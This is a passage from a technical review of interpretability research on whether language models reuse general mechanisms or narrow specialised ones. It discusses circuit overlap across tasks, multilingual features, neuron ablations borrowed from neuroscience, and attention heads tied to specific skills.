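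The mechanism also depends on the order of the prompt. If the question comes before the list, the model can check each item as it reads it and mark the ones that match. At the end it mostly relies on those marks, and swapping the queries has almost no effect. So the model has at least two ways of doing what looks like one operation, and a researcher who tested only one order would have missed one of them.

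### The same concepts in three languages

A mechanism can work across languages more easily if the model represents each concept the same way in all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They grouped the features involved into three parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer.

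The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", also in the prompt's language. Changing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym features had to be set to six times their normal strength, so the experiment shows that the operation can be changed independently, but not that the model ordinarily keeps it so separate from the other parts.

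Of the 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues classed as multilingual in this case, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough in all three to appear in the researchers' diagrams of the main steps. The model therefore shares some but not all of its processing across the three prompts, even in an example chosen because it worked well.

A broader test used paragraphs on many subjects and their translations. For each pair of languages, the researchers measured the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the two versions of a paragraph. They compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, since some features are active on almost any text. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to a language, while middle-layer features were shared much more. This makes sense, because a model has to process particular words as input and produce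 particular words as output.

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. The gap between the models was especially large for features shared between Chinese and the two European languages, where similar spelling can't explain the overlap. We would expect this if larger models learn more general concepts, but a comparison of two models is only weak evidence of a trend.

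The overlap also depends on how much text the model has processed. In an informal follow-up, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reported that the last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern, so stray activity is unlikely to have caused the increase. The model seems to build a fuller representation of the meaning, less tied to one language, as it processes more text.

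*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also found shared representations in models other than Claude, and changed the output language by altering a small set of features in the final layers.

Shared concepts don't guarantee equal ability in every language. Sun, Huang and colleagues note in *Bridging the Language Gap* that models can answer a question in English that requires linking several facts, but fail on the same question in another language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for "large" also often have stronger direct connections to the English word than to words in other languages.

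A feature that works across languages can still be narrow in subject. The features for small size work in English, French and Chinese but are only about size, much as the feature for a 6 and a 9 is used in both sums and journal citations but is only about those two digits. The features for opposites are better evidence for the general view because they work on heat as well as size.

### Is moving and selecting information enough for reasoning?

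Even if all these findings are correct, they may not explain much of a model's intelligence, because the heads mostly move and select information that other parts of the model supply. A filter head can find the fruit in any list, but another part of the model has to represent a peach as a fruit, and models hold a huge number of such associations. This arrangement fits the core-and-specialists view at least as well as the general view. It also resembles Samuels's library model, which has a few procedures and a very large library.

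The number of procedures also isn't that small. When Sharma and colleagues tested function-vector heads and induction heads as filter heads, both failed almost completely. If every broad kind of task needs its own set of heads, a model could have dozens or hundreds of fairly general mechanisms.

On the other hand, a lot of reasoning consists of selecting and copying. Suppose a problem states the rule "if A, then D" and the fact A. To conclude D, a model can find the rule whose condition matches the fact and copy that rule's conclusion, which is almost what an induction head does. The harder parts are handling rules with several conditions and choosing which rule to apply next.

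*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied these harder parts in four open models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each problem had between 8 and 18 facts and rules about letters. After seeing worked examples, the models wrote out their deductions in a fixed notation. Their uncertainty was low for most of the text and came mainly at three points, where they had to choose a fact, decide whether to add another, or choose a rule.

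Nguyen and colleagues patched one attention head at a time and found heads that mattered for each choice. The heads that read the facts and rules were generally in earlier layers than those that made the choices, and many heads had more than one of these functions. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the same three heads helped read facts, rules and the conditions of rules.

Disabling about 3% of the heads, chosen for these roles, reduced the share of correct steps almost to zero in all four models. With those heads intact, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%. The models still wrote in the right format, but their deductions no longer made sense. Disabling the same heads also reduced the models to guessing on two established logic benchmarks with different content.

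Nguyen and colleagues also tested the damaged models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Disabling the heads for one kind of choice did no more harm than disabling random heads, but disabling all three groups did substantially more. So the heads aren't used only for formal deduction. They may do a kind of reasoning that many subjects need, or something more basic that almost any question requires, such as reading the prompt and comparing its parts.

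The mechanism is probably less tidy outside this fixed notation, which always determines where the next fact and the next rule should go. When the model reasons in ordinary prose, it also has to work out what counts as a fact or a rule, and some of the premises it needs may not be in the text.

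## Comparing circuits across tasks

Researchers compare the circuits for different tasks to find out whether a model reuses the same parts. The results depend heavily on whether they count attention heads, neurons or connections, and on how they test whether two circuits do the same thing.

### Names and colours

The best-known circuit in a language model identifies indirect objects. After "Matthew and Robert had fun at the school. Robert gave a ring to", the next word should be "Matthew". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues described this circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium and compares it with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. A typical prompt for that task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow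 lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour.

Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it, though the tasks look quite different. Merullo and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, starting with the heads that affect the output directly and working back to the heads that influence those. They found that both circuits have three steps.

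| Step | Indirect objects | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads respond to the second "Robert" | The same kinds of head respond to the second "pencil" |
| Use it to steer later heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads steer them towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy "Matthew", and a negative mover head lowers the score of "Robert" | Mover heads copy "blue" |

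Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads for each task. The circuits had 25 heads in common. Only the indirect-object circuit used the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and only the coloured-objects circuit used the three content-gatherer heads. The Jaccard overlap, out of all the heads in either circuit, is therefore:

J = 25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 25/32 ≈ 0.78

Merullo and colleagues report a 78% overlap between the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits, which is 25 shared heads out of the 32 that appear in either circuit. The shared heads make up 86% of the indirect-object circuit (25 of 29) and 89% of the coloured-objects circuit (25 of 28), so it's worth checking which total an overlap figure uses.

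On the coloured-objects task, GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Its three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't help. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

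The researchers had to know the right answer to tell the heads where to attend, which makes the size of this improvement less impressive. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help. The inhibition heads are more interesting, because changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, just as they normally attend less to the repeated name. So the link between inhibition heads and mover heads also works for colours, even though the model doesn't normally use it well there.

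The circuits for other tasks overlapped less with these two. In one task, the model had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Of the 18 components in the circuit for this task, four were also in the coloured-objects circuit and three were in the indirect-object circuit. In the capital-cities circuit, only four of the 16 components were in both of those circuits, and all four were mover heads. This fits the reuse view, since the model seems to use the same heads to copy an answer after finding it in different ways.

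The two tasks share fewer of their most important heads in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for indirect objects with the ten for coloured objects. The two sets had five heads in common in GPT-2 Large, a Jaccard overlap of 5/15, or 0.33, and none in GPT-2 XL. But many of the heads in GPT-2 XL were still mover heads, and some from the indirect-object circuit did the same job on coloured objects, although they were not among the ten most important for that task. A larger model may have more heads that can do each job, in which case two tasks can use the same procedure through different heads.

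### A circuit that works too well

The usual explanation of the indirect-object circuit is that it ignores repeated names and outputs the one that remains. This method should fail if both names are repeated, for example if "Matthew was happy" comes before the sentence about the ring. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested prompts like this on GPT-2 Small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The model still gave the right name about 89% of the probability it divided between the two.

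When the researchers searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found every head from the original circuit. The connections overlapped by 92% when the recipient's name appeared twice and by 85% when it appeared three times. So the model seems to use one set of heads for several versions of the task, though the simple explanation of what those heads do must be incomplete.

The original circuit did better on the new prompts than the whole model. When a prompt mentioned the recipient three times, the circuit scored the right name 3.2 higher than the wrong one, compared with 1.2 for the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to their test method, which replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. This removed the paths that would have signalled that the recipient's name was repeated too. The circuit could therefore detect only the repetition of the giver's name,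 which is always the wrong answer.

A circuit can pass an ablation test by a method that the full model doesn't use. This can make comparisons between tasks misleading, because researchers often treat an isolated circuit's good performance on two tasks as evidence that the same mechanism handles both.

### When different tasks have the same circuit

When two tasks share most of their components, those components may be necessary for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

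Li and Subramani estimated which parts mattered for each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit, S, consisted of the parts that were important in at least half of its examples. They used two measures:

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ C(i)| / |C(i)|

specificity gap = (accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is disabled) − (average accuracy lost when each other task's circuit is disabled)

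Here C(i), the circuit for example i, is the set of parts that are important for that example. Reuse measures how much of each example's circuit is also in the circuit for the whole task. The specificity gap is how much more a task's score drops, in percentage points, when its own circuit is disabled than when other tasks' circuits are. If disabling the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and disabling the other circuits lowers it by an average of 59, the gap is only 1 point, however important the addition circuit is.

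| Result | Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks | Circuits made of MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between different tasks | 0.56 on average | Near zero for almost every pair |

The model seems to use much the same components for everything, but different neurons for almost every example, even within a single task. A second search method gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points.

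The component results are weaker evidence for the general view than they seem, because whole MLP blocks account for much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, the circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 of these blocks and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% is 23 components. Any two sets of 23 blocks from the same 26 must share at least 20, which gives a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.77. Each block also contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can rely on the same block without using any of the same neurons.

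The neuron results don't establish the narrow view either. Nikankin and colleagues found that different sums rely on different heuristic neurons, so we would expect low reuse for addition even if all the neurons belong to one system. The neuron circuits also leave out attention heads. Disabling the neuron circuit for indirect objects had no effect on that task. This fits Merullo and colleagues' earlier finding that MLP blocks play almost no part in it.

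In Li and Subramani's tests on Gemma 2 2B, features were about as specific to each task as neurons and only slightly more consistent between examples.

Addition was the only task that clearly had components of its own. When the researchers disabled only the components that addition didn't share with another task, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average. When they did the same for each of the other five tasks, the remaining tasks were harmed about as much as the task itself, or more.

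### What 78% shows

The overlap of 0.78 can't be compared directly with the overlap of 0.56 between circuits for different tasks. Merullo and colleagues, who reported 0.78, counted only attention heads, in an older model, and kept the top 2%. Li and Subramani, who reported 0.56, counted both heads and MLP blocks and kept the top 10%. Two random selections would overlap by about 0.01 with the 2% cutoff and 0.05 with the 10% cutoff, so both results are far above chance.

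The circuit found depends at least as much on the search method as on the task. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, much lower than the overlap between circuits that one method found for two different tasks. An overlap figure therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same model and method.

Merullo and colleagues also compared circuits for tasks involving later years and capital cities, and found much less overlap. They showed that the mover heads respond to the inhibition heads in the same way on both of the original tasks. Li and Subramani object that the study didn't check whether the shared heads are simply necessary for every task, and nobody disabled those heads to measure the effect on unrelated tasks. Still, the evidence that the two original tasks share a procedure for choosing between candidates is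 fairly strong. Merullo and colleagues also hope to explain language models with a relatively small number of general building blocks. The evidence supports that much more weakly, because they chose the coloured-objects task on the grounds that it seemed to need a similar strategy.

### Nineteen ways to get distracted

Comparing more tasks makes it easier to tell a common core from parts that only some pairs of tasks share. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) made such a comparison for contextual entrainment, a weakness it identified in which models give higher scores to tokens that already appeared in the prompt, even random ones. For example, a model is more likely to complete "The capital of China is" with "Tokyo" if the prompt first says "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." Disabling certain attention heads reduces the effect, and the paper argued that these heads are largely specific to each kind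 of question.

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 19 relations, such as countries and their capitals, objects and their colours, and parts and wholes. For each relation, they searched for the best 80 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to disable. They also ran one search on all the relations together.

On average, the 80 heads for a single relation included 33 of the 80 from the combined search, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The two sets still differed in most of their heads (a Jaccard overlap of 0.26), but the shared heads mattered most. Zheng and Shi measured how much of the distraction each set removed, where 1 means all of it and higher values mean that the model favoured the right answer even more than it did without the distraction. The 80 heads that came up most often in the 19 searches scored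 1.35, close to the 1.40 for heads chosen separately for each relation. Heads that rarely came up scored 0.08.

Zheng and Shi also point out that 75 of the 80 heads from the combined search appeared in at least one of the 19 separate searches. This overlap is less striking, because about 63 would be expected to appear by chance.

The heads weren't entirely general. A set worked best on the relation it came from, and somewhat better on similar relations than on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a mixture of a shared core and more specialised heads, much as the core-and-specialists view predicts. However, the core isn't essential. When they took the heads found for a whole family of relations and replaced those in the combined set with the next best, the new set still scored 0.96. Disabling any of many combinations of heads can therefore reduce the distraction, and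 a search that returns only one of them can make the mechanism look more specific than it is.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether each circuit corresponds to one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that one circuit can hide several mechanisms.

They began by deliberately mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model is told which object is in which box and must then say what a particular box contains. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit performs as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with the whole circuit disabled. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

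| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 98% of the connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits, and most of those were in only one. The search had mostly combined two circuits, even though the result looks like a general mechanism for both tasks. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful without being a single mechanism.

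Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They changed the wording, the number of items or the subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on other variants. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

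The total reflects entity binding more than tasks in general, because 101 of the 136 pairs came from it. Some of the failures may also be small, since a circuit counted as failing whenever it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise. But the seven pairs that failed in both directions are good evidence that a model can use more than one mechanism for what people would call one task.

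### Many circuits, one mechanism

Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the sixth word. Four conditions each used words of a different frequency, and a fifth mixed them. Three searches per condition in each model produced 75 circuits.

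In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency levels had an average overlap of 0.37, counted in connections. Circuits from repeated searches at the same level overlapped by only 0.39, so the low overlap between levels is little evidence of separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections that differ between conditions are specialised. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. On average, the added connections helped 81% to 97% as much in the other conditions as in their own. Connections specialised for rare words, for example, should help much more with rare words than with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three conditions did nearly as well as the full circuits.

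This probably happens because the model has several routes that can do the same job. The search removes connections one at a time and keeps those it can't remove without changing the output too much. Once it has removed one route, it has to keep another, so tiny differences between prompts can determine which route ends up in the circuit.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. In six of these models, separate ablations had confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

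### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies agree on copying, the one kind of task they both examined. Rai and colleagues included nine pairs of copying variants, and in every pair, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. Makou and colleagues also repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are", and again found different-looking circuits that were mostly interchangeable. They argue that a difference in structure doesn't prove a difference in mechanism, which is compatible with entity binding having several mechanisms.

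The copying results make the 86 one-way pairs harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rarer-word circuits being larger. Rai and colleagues kept all their circuits the same size, so that explanation doesn't apply directly, but a harder variant could still need extra connections within the same mechanism. One-way transfer is therefore much weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failure in both directions.

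Both studies also suggest that overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits are interchangeable. In Rai and colleagues' results, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for those that worked in one, and 0.45 for those that worked in neither, so overlap alone would not distinguish the first two groups.

### How many mechanisms are there?

Counting mechanisms can't alone settle the dispute between the narrow and general views, because the number depends on the size of the unit. If the unit is large enough, every task will use it. A whole model treated as one unit is general by definition. With very small units, almost every example uses a different set, and the model looks like a huge collection of narrow mechanisms. Li and Subramani got both results from the same models on the same tasks.

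Comparing attention heads is a popular compromise, but a list of heads leaves out how they are connected. According to the reuse view, those connections are much of what distinguishes one task from another. In the largest model they studied, Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to every condition, first alone and then with all the other outgoing connections from the same components. Restoring the other connections raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

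Heads also vary between training runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small models repeatedly from different random starting weights and matched each head to its closest counterpart in the other copies. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity of attention patterns (where 1 means identical) fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. The residual stream was more stable. A count of heads in the middle layers may therefore describe one training run better than it describes that kind of model in general.

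One way to avoid choosing a unit is to count two circuits as the same mechanism if each works on the other's examples. This is probably the most useful test, because it depends on what the circuits do, but it doesn't always give a definite number of mechanisms. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list tended to work well on each other's questions, and transfer got weaker as the positions got further apart. The circuit for the first position may work for the second, and the second for the third, without the first working for the eighth, so there is no obvious place to divide the circuits into separate mechanisms.

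Another option is to prefer the set of mechanisms that gives the shortest accurate description of the model. Listing Merullo and colleagues' two circuits separately takes 29 + 28 = 57 entries, while listing the shared heads only once takes 32. This supports treating the shared heads as one mechanism with two sets of additions. But the length of a description depends on its vocabulary. In GPT-2 XL, the top ten heads for the two tasks were all different. Combining the tasks would therefore not shorten a list of those heads, though it would shorten a description in terms of steps such as "copy the word with the most attention".

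Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights themselves. It writes the model's weights W as a sum of simpler pieces,

W = P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)

and looks for pieces such that any one input needs only a few of them. A piece can include part of an attention head and part of an MLP block in another layer, so researchers don't have to assume that mechanisms follow the boundaries in the architecture. They do have to decide how to trade off the simplicity of each piece against the number of pieces an input needs. Different tradeoffs can give different values of n, so this method makes the choice of unit more principled but doesn't remove it.

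### The case for neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, think the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than those in the circuit comparisons. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the computation, rather than only checking whether the texts that activate it share an obvious theme.

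In one study, the model depended mainly on its neurons' strongest activations. Disabling the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that was occasionally used for tornadoes.

AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description was harder. When the neuron was disabled, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could possibly repair.

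This seriously challenges the idea that neurons are too polysemantic to study. Neurons are also more practical to study than features, because they are already in the model. To find features, researchers have to train a separate tool, which can introduce errors. But a neuron with a clear role isn't necessarily a whole mechanism. Tigges and colleagues show that many neurons can be understood individually, which is compatible with Li and Subramani's finding that few of them recur across examples of a task.

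The best unit of analysis depends on the question. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are used for addition. Treating all 28 as one mechanism makes sense when testing whether the model adds months and ordinary numbers by the same method. To find out why an answer is off by one, it is better to look at just the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even.

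## Disabling neurons: tests borrowed from neuroscience

After brain damage, some people can no longer recognise faces but can still recognise objects. The brain may handle faces separately, or faces may be harder to tell apart, so that slight damage to one general system affects them first. But psychologists have also studied a person who had trouble recognising objects and reading yet recognised faces normally, and a difference in difficulty can't explain both cases.

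Psychologists call it a double dissociation when damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to part B does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes this pattern as neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity.

But the test has weaknesses. Suppose a network has two parts, X and Y. Task 1 gets 80% of its performance from X and 20% from Y, and task 2 gets 20% from X and 80% from Y. Disabling X harms task 1 much more than task 2, and disabling Y does the reverse, even though both tasks use both parts.

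Double dissociations are also easy to find between very small parts of a model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, disabling the features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 should harm 36 + 59 and spare 27 + 48, and disabling those for numbers that end in 7 and 8 should do the reverse. Yet both sums use the same ability. To establish that a model has a module for a whole kind of task, researchers need to use one task to identify the important neurons, then show that disabling them harms other tasks of that kind.

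Finally, a double dissociation reveals only the processing that two tasks don't share. They could share most of their processing, but damage to the shared part would harm both tasks, so it wouldn't count as a dissociation.

### From brain scans to language models

Neuroscientists often find specialised brain regions with a localiser. They scan people in two conditions that differ in one important respect, and look for regions that are more active in one of them. Four of the networks they have found matter here:

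- The language network responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. It handles both grammar and word meanings, in speech and in writing, but not maths or music.
- The multiple-demand network becomes more active as many kinds of task get harder, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and memory tasks.
- The theory-of-mind network is active when people think about what others believe or feel.
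- The intuitive-physics network is active when people predict how objects will behave.

In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the language localiser to 18 language models. They found the units whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. Setting these units to zero harmed performance on language tasks more than disabling the same number of other units did. In an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where some of them work, they compared the effect to a stroke that damages language and leaves everything else intact. Their results for reasoning were mixed.

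Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that these units form a language network. Some neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to select these neurons. Even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance, so disabling them could do a lot of damage even if they have no special connection with language.

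The localisers for reasoning did badly in a larger test. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, studied 11 language models and five models that also accept images. To find theory-of-mind units, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about misleading photographs. To find maths units, they compared hard sums with easy ones.

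Disabling the most active 1% of units hurt performance no more than disabling random units. On one set of maths problems, disabling the least active units did the most harm. On all three theory-of-mind tests, disabling the maths units did more harm than disabling the theory-of-mind units.

This is better evidence against the localisers than against modules, because a unit can be very active without affecting the answer. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites a similar result, in which the neurons most active for one human language had almost no language-specific effect when researchers intervened on them.

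### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They used 46 tasks from four domains, each domain corresponding to one of the four brain networks, and tested six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In one social task, the original prompt said that Ali had just won a competition and the altered prompt said that Ali had lost. The model had to say how Ali felt. For each neuron n, the researchers calculated

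score(n) = (z(n) − z′(n)) × g(n)

where z(n) and z′(n) are the neuron's activations on the original and altered prompts, and g(n) is how fast the model's preference for the original answer changes with that activation. If a neuron's activations are 3 and 1, and g is 0.5, it scores 1. A high score means that the neuron responds to the difference between the prompts and that its response affects the answer.

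Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the Jaccard overlap between the neurons for every pair of tasks. Then they tested each task's neurons on all the other tasks by replacing those neurons' activations with their activations on the altered prompt.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
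|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 points | 2.5 points |

All six models showed the same overall pattern. When the researchers grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Groups based on how similar the prompts were in wording or meaning scored 0.39 at best.

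The researchers also gave an example of a double dissociation. They asked Qwen2.5-32B about a rubber band left in a hot car. When they disabled its language neurons, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Disabling its physical-reasoning neurons instead made it get the physics wrong, though it still wrote grammatically.

They also repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 Small, which did well on the language tasks but usually gave the same answer to both prompts in a reasoning pair. The analysis separated language from everything else but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the vocabulary of the tasks alone doesn't create the pattern. It is weaker evidence that modules develop along with ability, because a method that identifies the neurons behind correct answers will detect little in a model that rarely gives them.

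### How separate are the domains?

The results are strong evidence that these models have some specialisation by domain, but the separation is less complete than it appears from the headline figures. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, so most of those neurons differ even within a domain. Tasks in different domains share only about 6%, but that is still far more than the 0.1% that two random selections would share.

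The specialisation is also concentrated in the highest-scoring neurons. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger selections inevitably overlap more, which explains some of this change. But disabling the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B also lowered performance by 16.6 points across domains, compared with 43.0 within them.

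The average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the pairs of tasks within a domain. Eight of those 20 tasks cover only four kinds of calculation, each written once in digits and once in words. If every domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between losses within and across domains wasn't statistically significant.

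The comparison with brain damage is fairly loose too. A stroke destroys neurons, but Han and colleagues mainly gave neurons activations that pointed to the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered scores within formal reasoning by 32.9 points. Replacing the same activations with averages lowered scores by only 8.0 points, and setting them to zero lowered scores by 6.2. So altering these neurons can easily make the model answer wrongly, but it can do most of the tasks without them.

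### What nearly identical prompts can't show

Any neuron that is equally active on both prompts in a pair scores zero, however much the model's answers depend on it. For 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, such neurons could include those that represent the 86, recognise the plus sign or register that the answer should be a number. A general mechanism could therefore contribute to all 46 tasks without appearing in the results.

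The main ablation test also misses neurons whose activations match their replacements, since the swap changes nothing. Setting activations to zero would reveal these neurons, but the researchers did this only to neurons they had already selected by score.

They also scored neurons only at the last position in the prompt, and looked only at MLP neurons. Studying only MLP neurons leaves out attention heads, which provide some of the best evidence for general mechanisms. The choice of unit matters a lot, because Li and Subramani found specialised neurons but widely shared components in the same models.

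The modules that Han and colleagues found are not necessarily narrow. The formal-reasoning domain includes arithmetic, syllogisms, sorting numbers and predicting what Python code will print. A mechanism that helped with all of these would be general by ordinary standards. The brain's counterpart to such a mechanism, the multiple-demand network, is a standard example of a general system. The results therefore fit a model with several fairly broad mechanisms at least as well as one with thousands of narrow ones.

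These groups of neurons also haven't been shown to be modules in Fodor's stricter sense. Selective damage is only one of his nine marks of a module, and nobody has tested whether the groups are encapsulated, which he considered more important.

### Attention heads for one skill, and heads for nearly all of them

Researchers can find parts that many tasks need if they disable them without relying on matched prompts. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, did this with attention heads. They disabled many different random sets of heads, measured the model's score each time, and fitted the equation

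score ≈ b + Σ x(h)

where b is the normal score, x(h) is the effect of disabling head h, and the sum runs over the disabled heads. They looked for values that fitted the scores while keeping most of the effects at zero. This took as few as 100 tests, while testing each head in Llama-3.1-8B separately would take 1,024.

Disabling the five most important maths heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths problems by 41 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 60. Average scores on four general tests fell by only about one point. The researchers also found separate heads for writing code, swearing and rhyming.

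In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling two heads caused most of the loss in maths. Nikankin and colleagues had found that these same heads copy the two numbers in a sum to the position of the equals sign. Disabling them stops the numbers from reaching the neurons that add them, so the loss is specific to maths even though other parts of the model do the calculation. Bair and colleagues also found that a model did badly when they kept the task-specific heads and disabled most of the others.

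They also found what they call universal heads, mostly in the first two layers. Disabling one such head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths scores by 81 points, coding scores by 63 and general scores by 38. The model then often repeated a single sentence on maths problems, and it answered every question on one coding test with the same function for checking prime numbers.

These failures suggest that universal heads do basic processing that the model needs to produce coherent text. One of them attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. These heads are quite different from Fodor's general system, which weighs evidence from every subject, but they do show that many tasks depend on the same parts of the model. Bair and colleagues removed the universal heads from their lists before measuring how specific the remaining heads were, so their main results make the models look more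 modular than they are.

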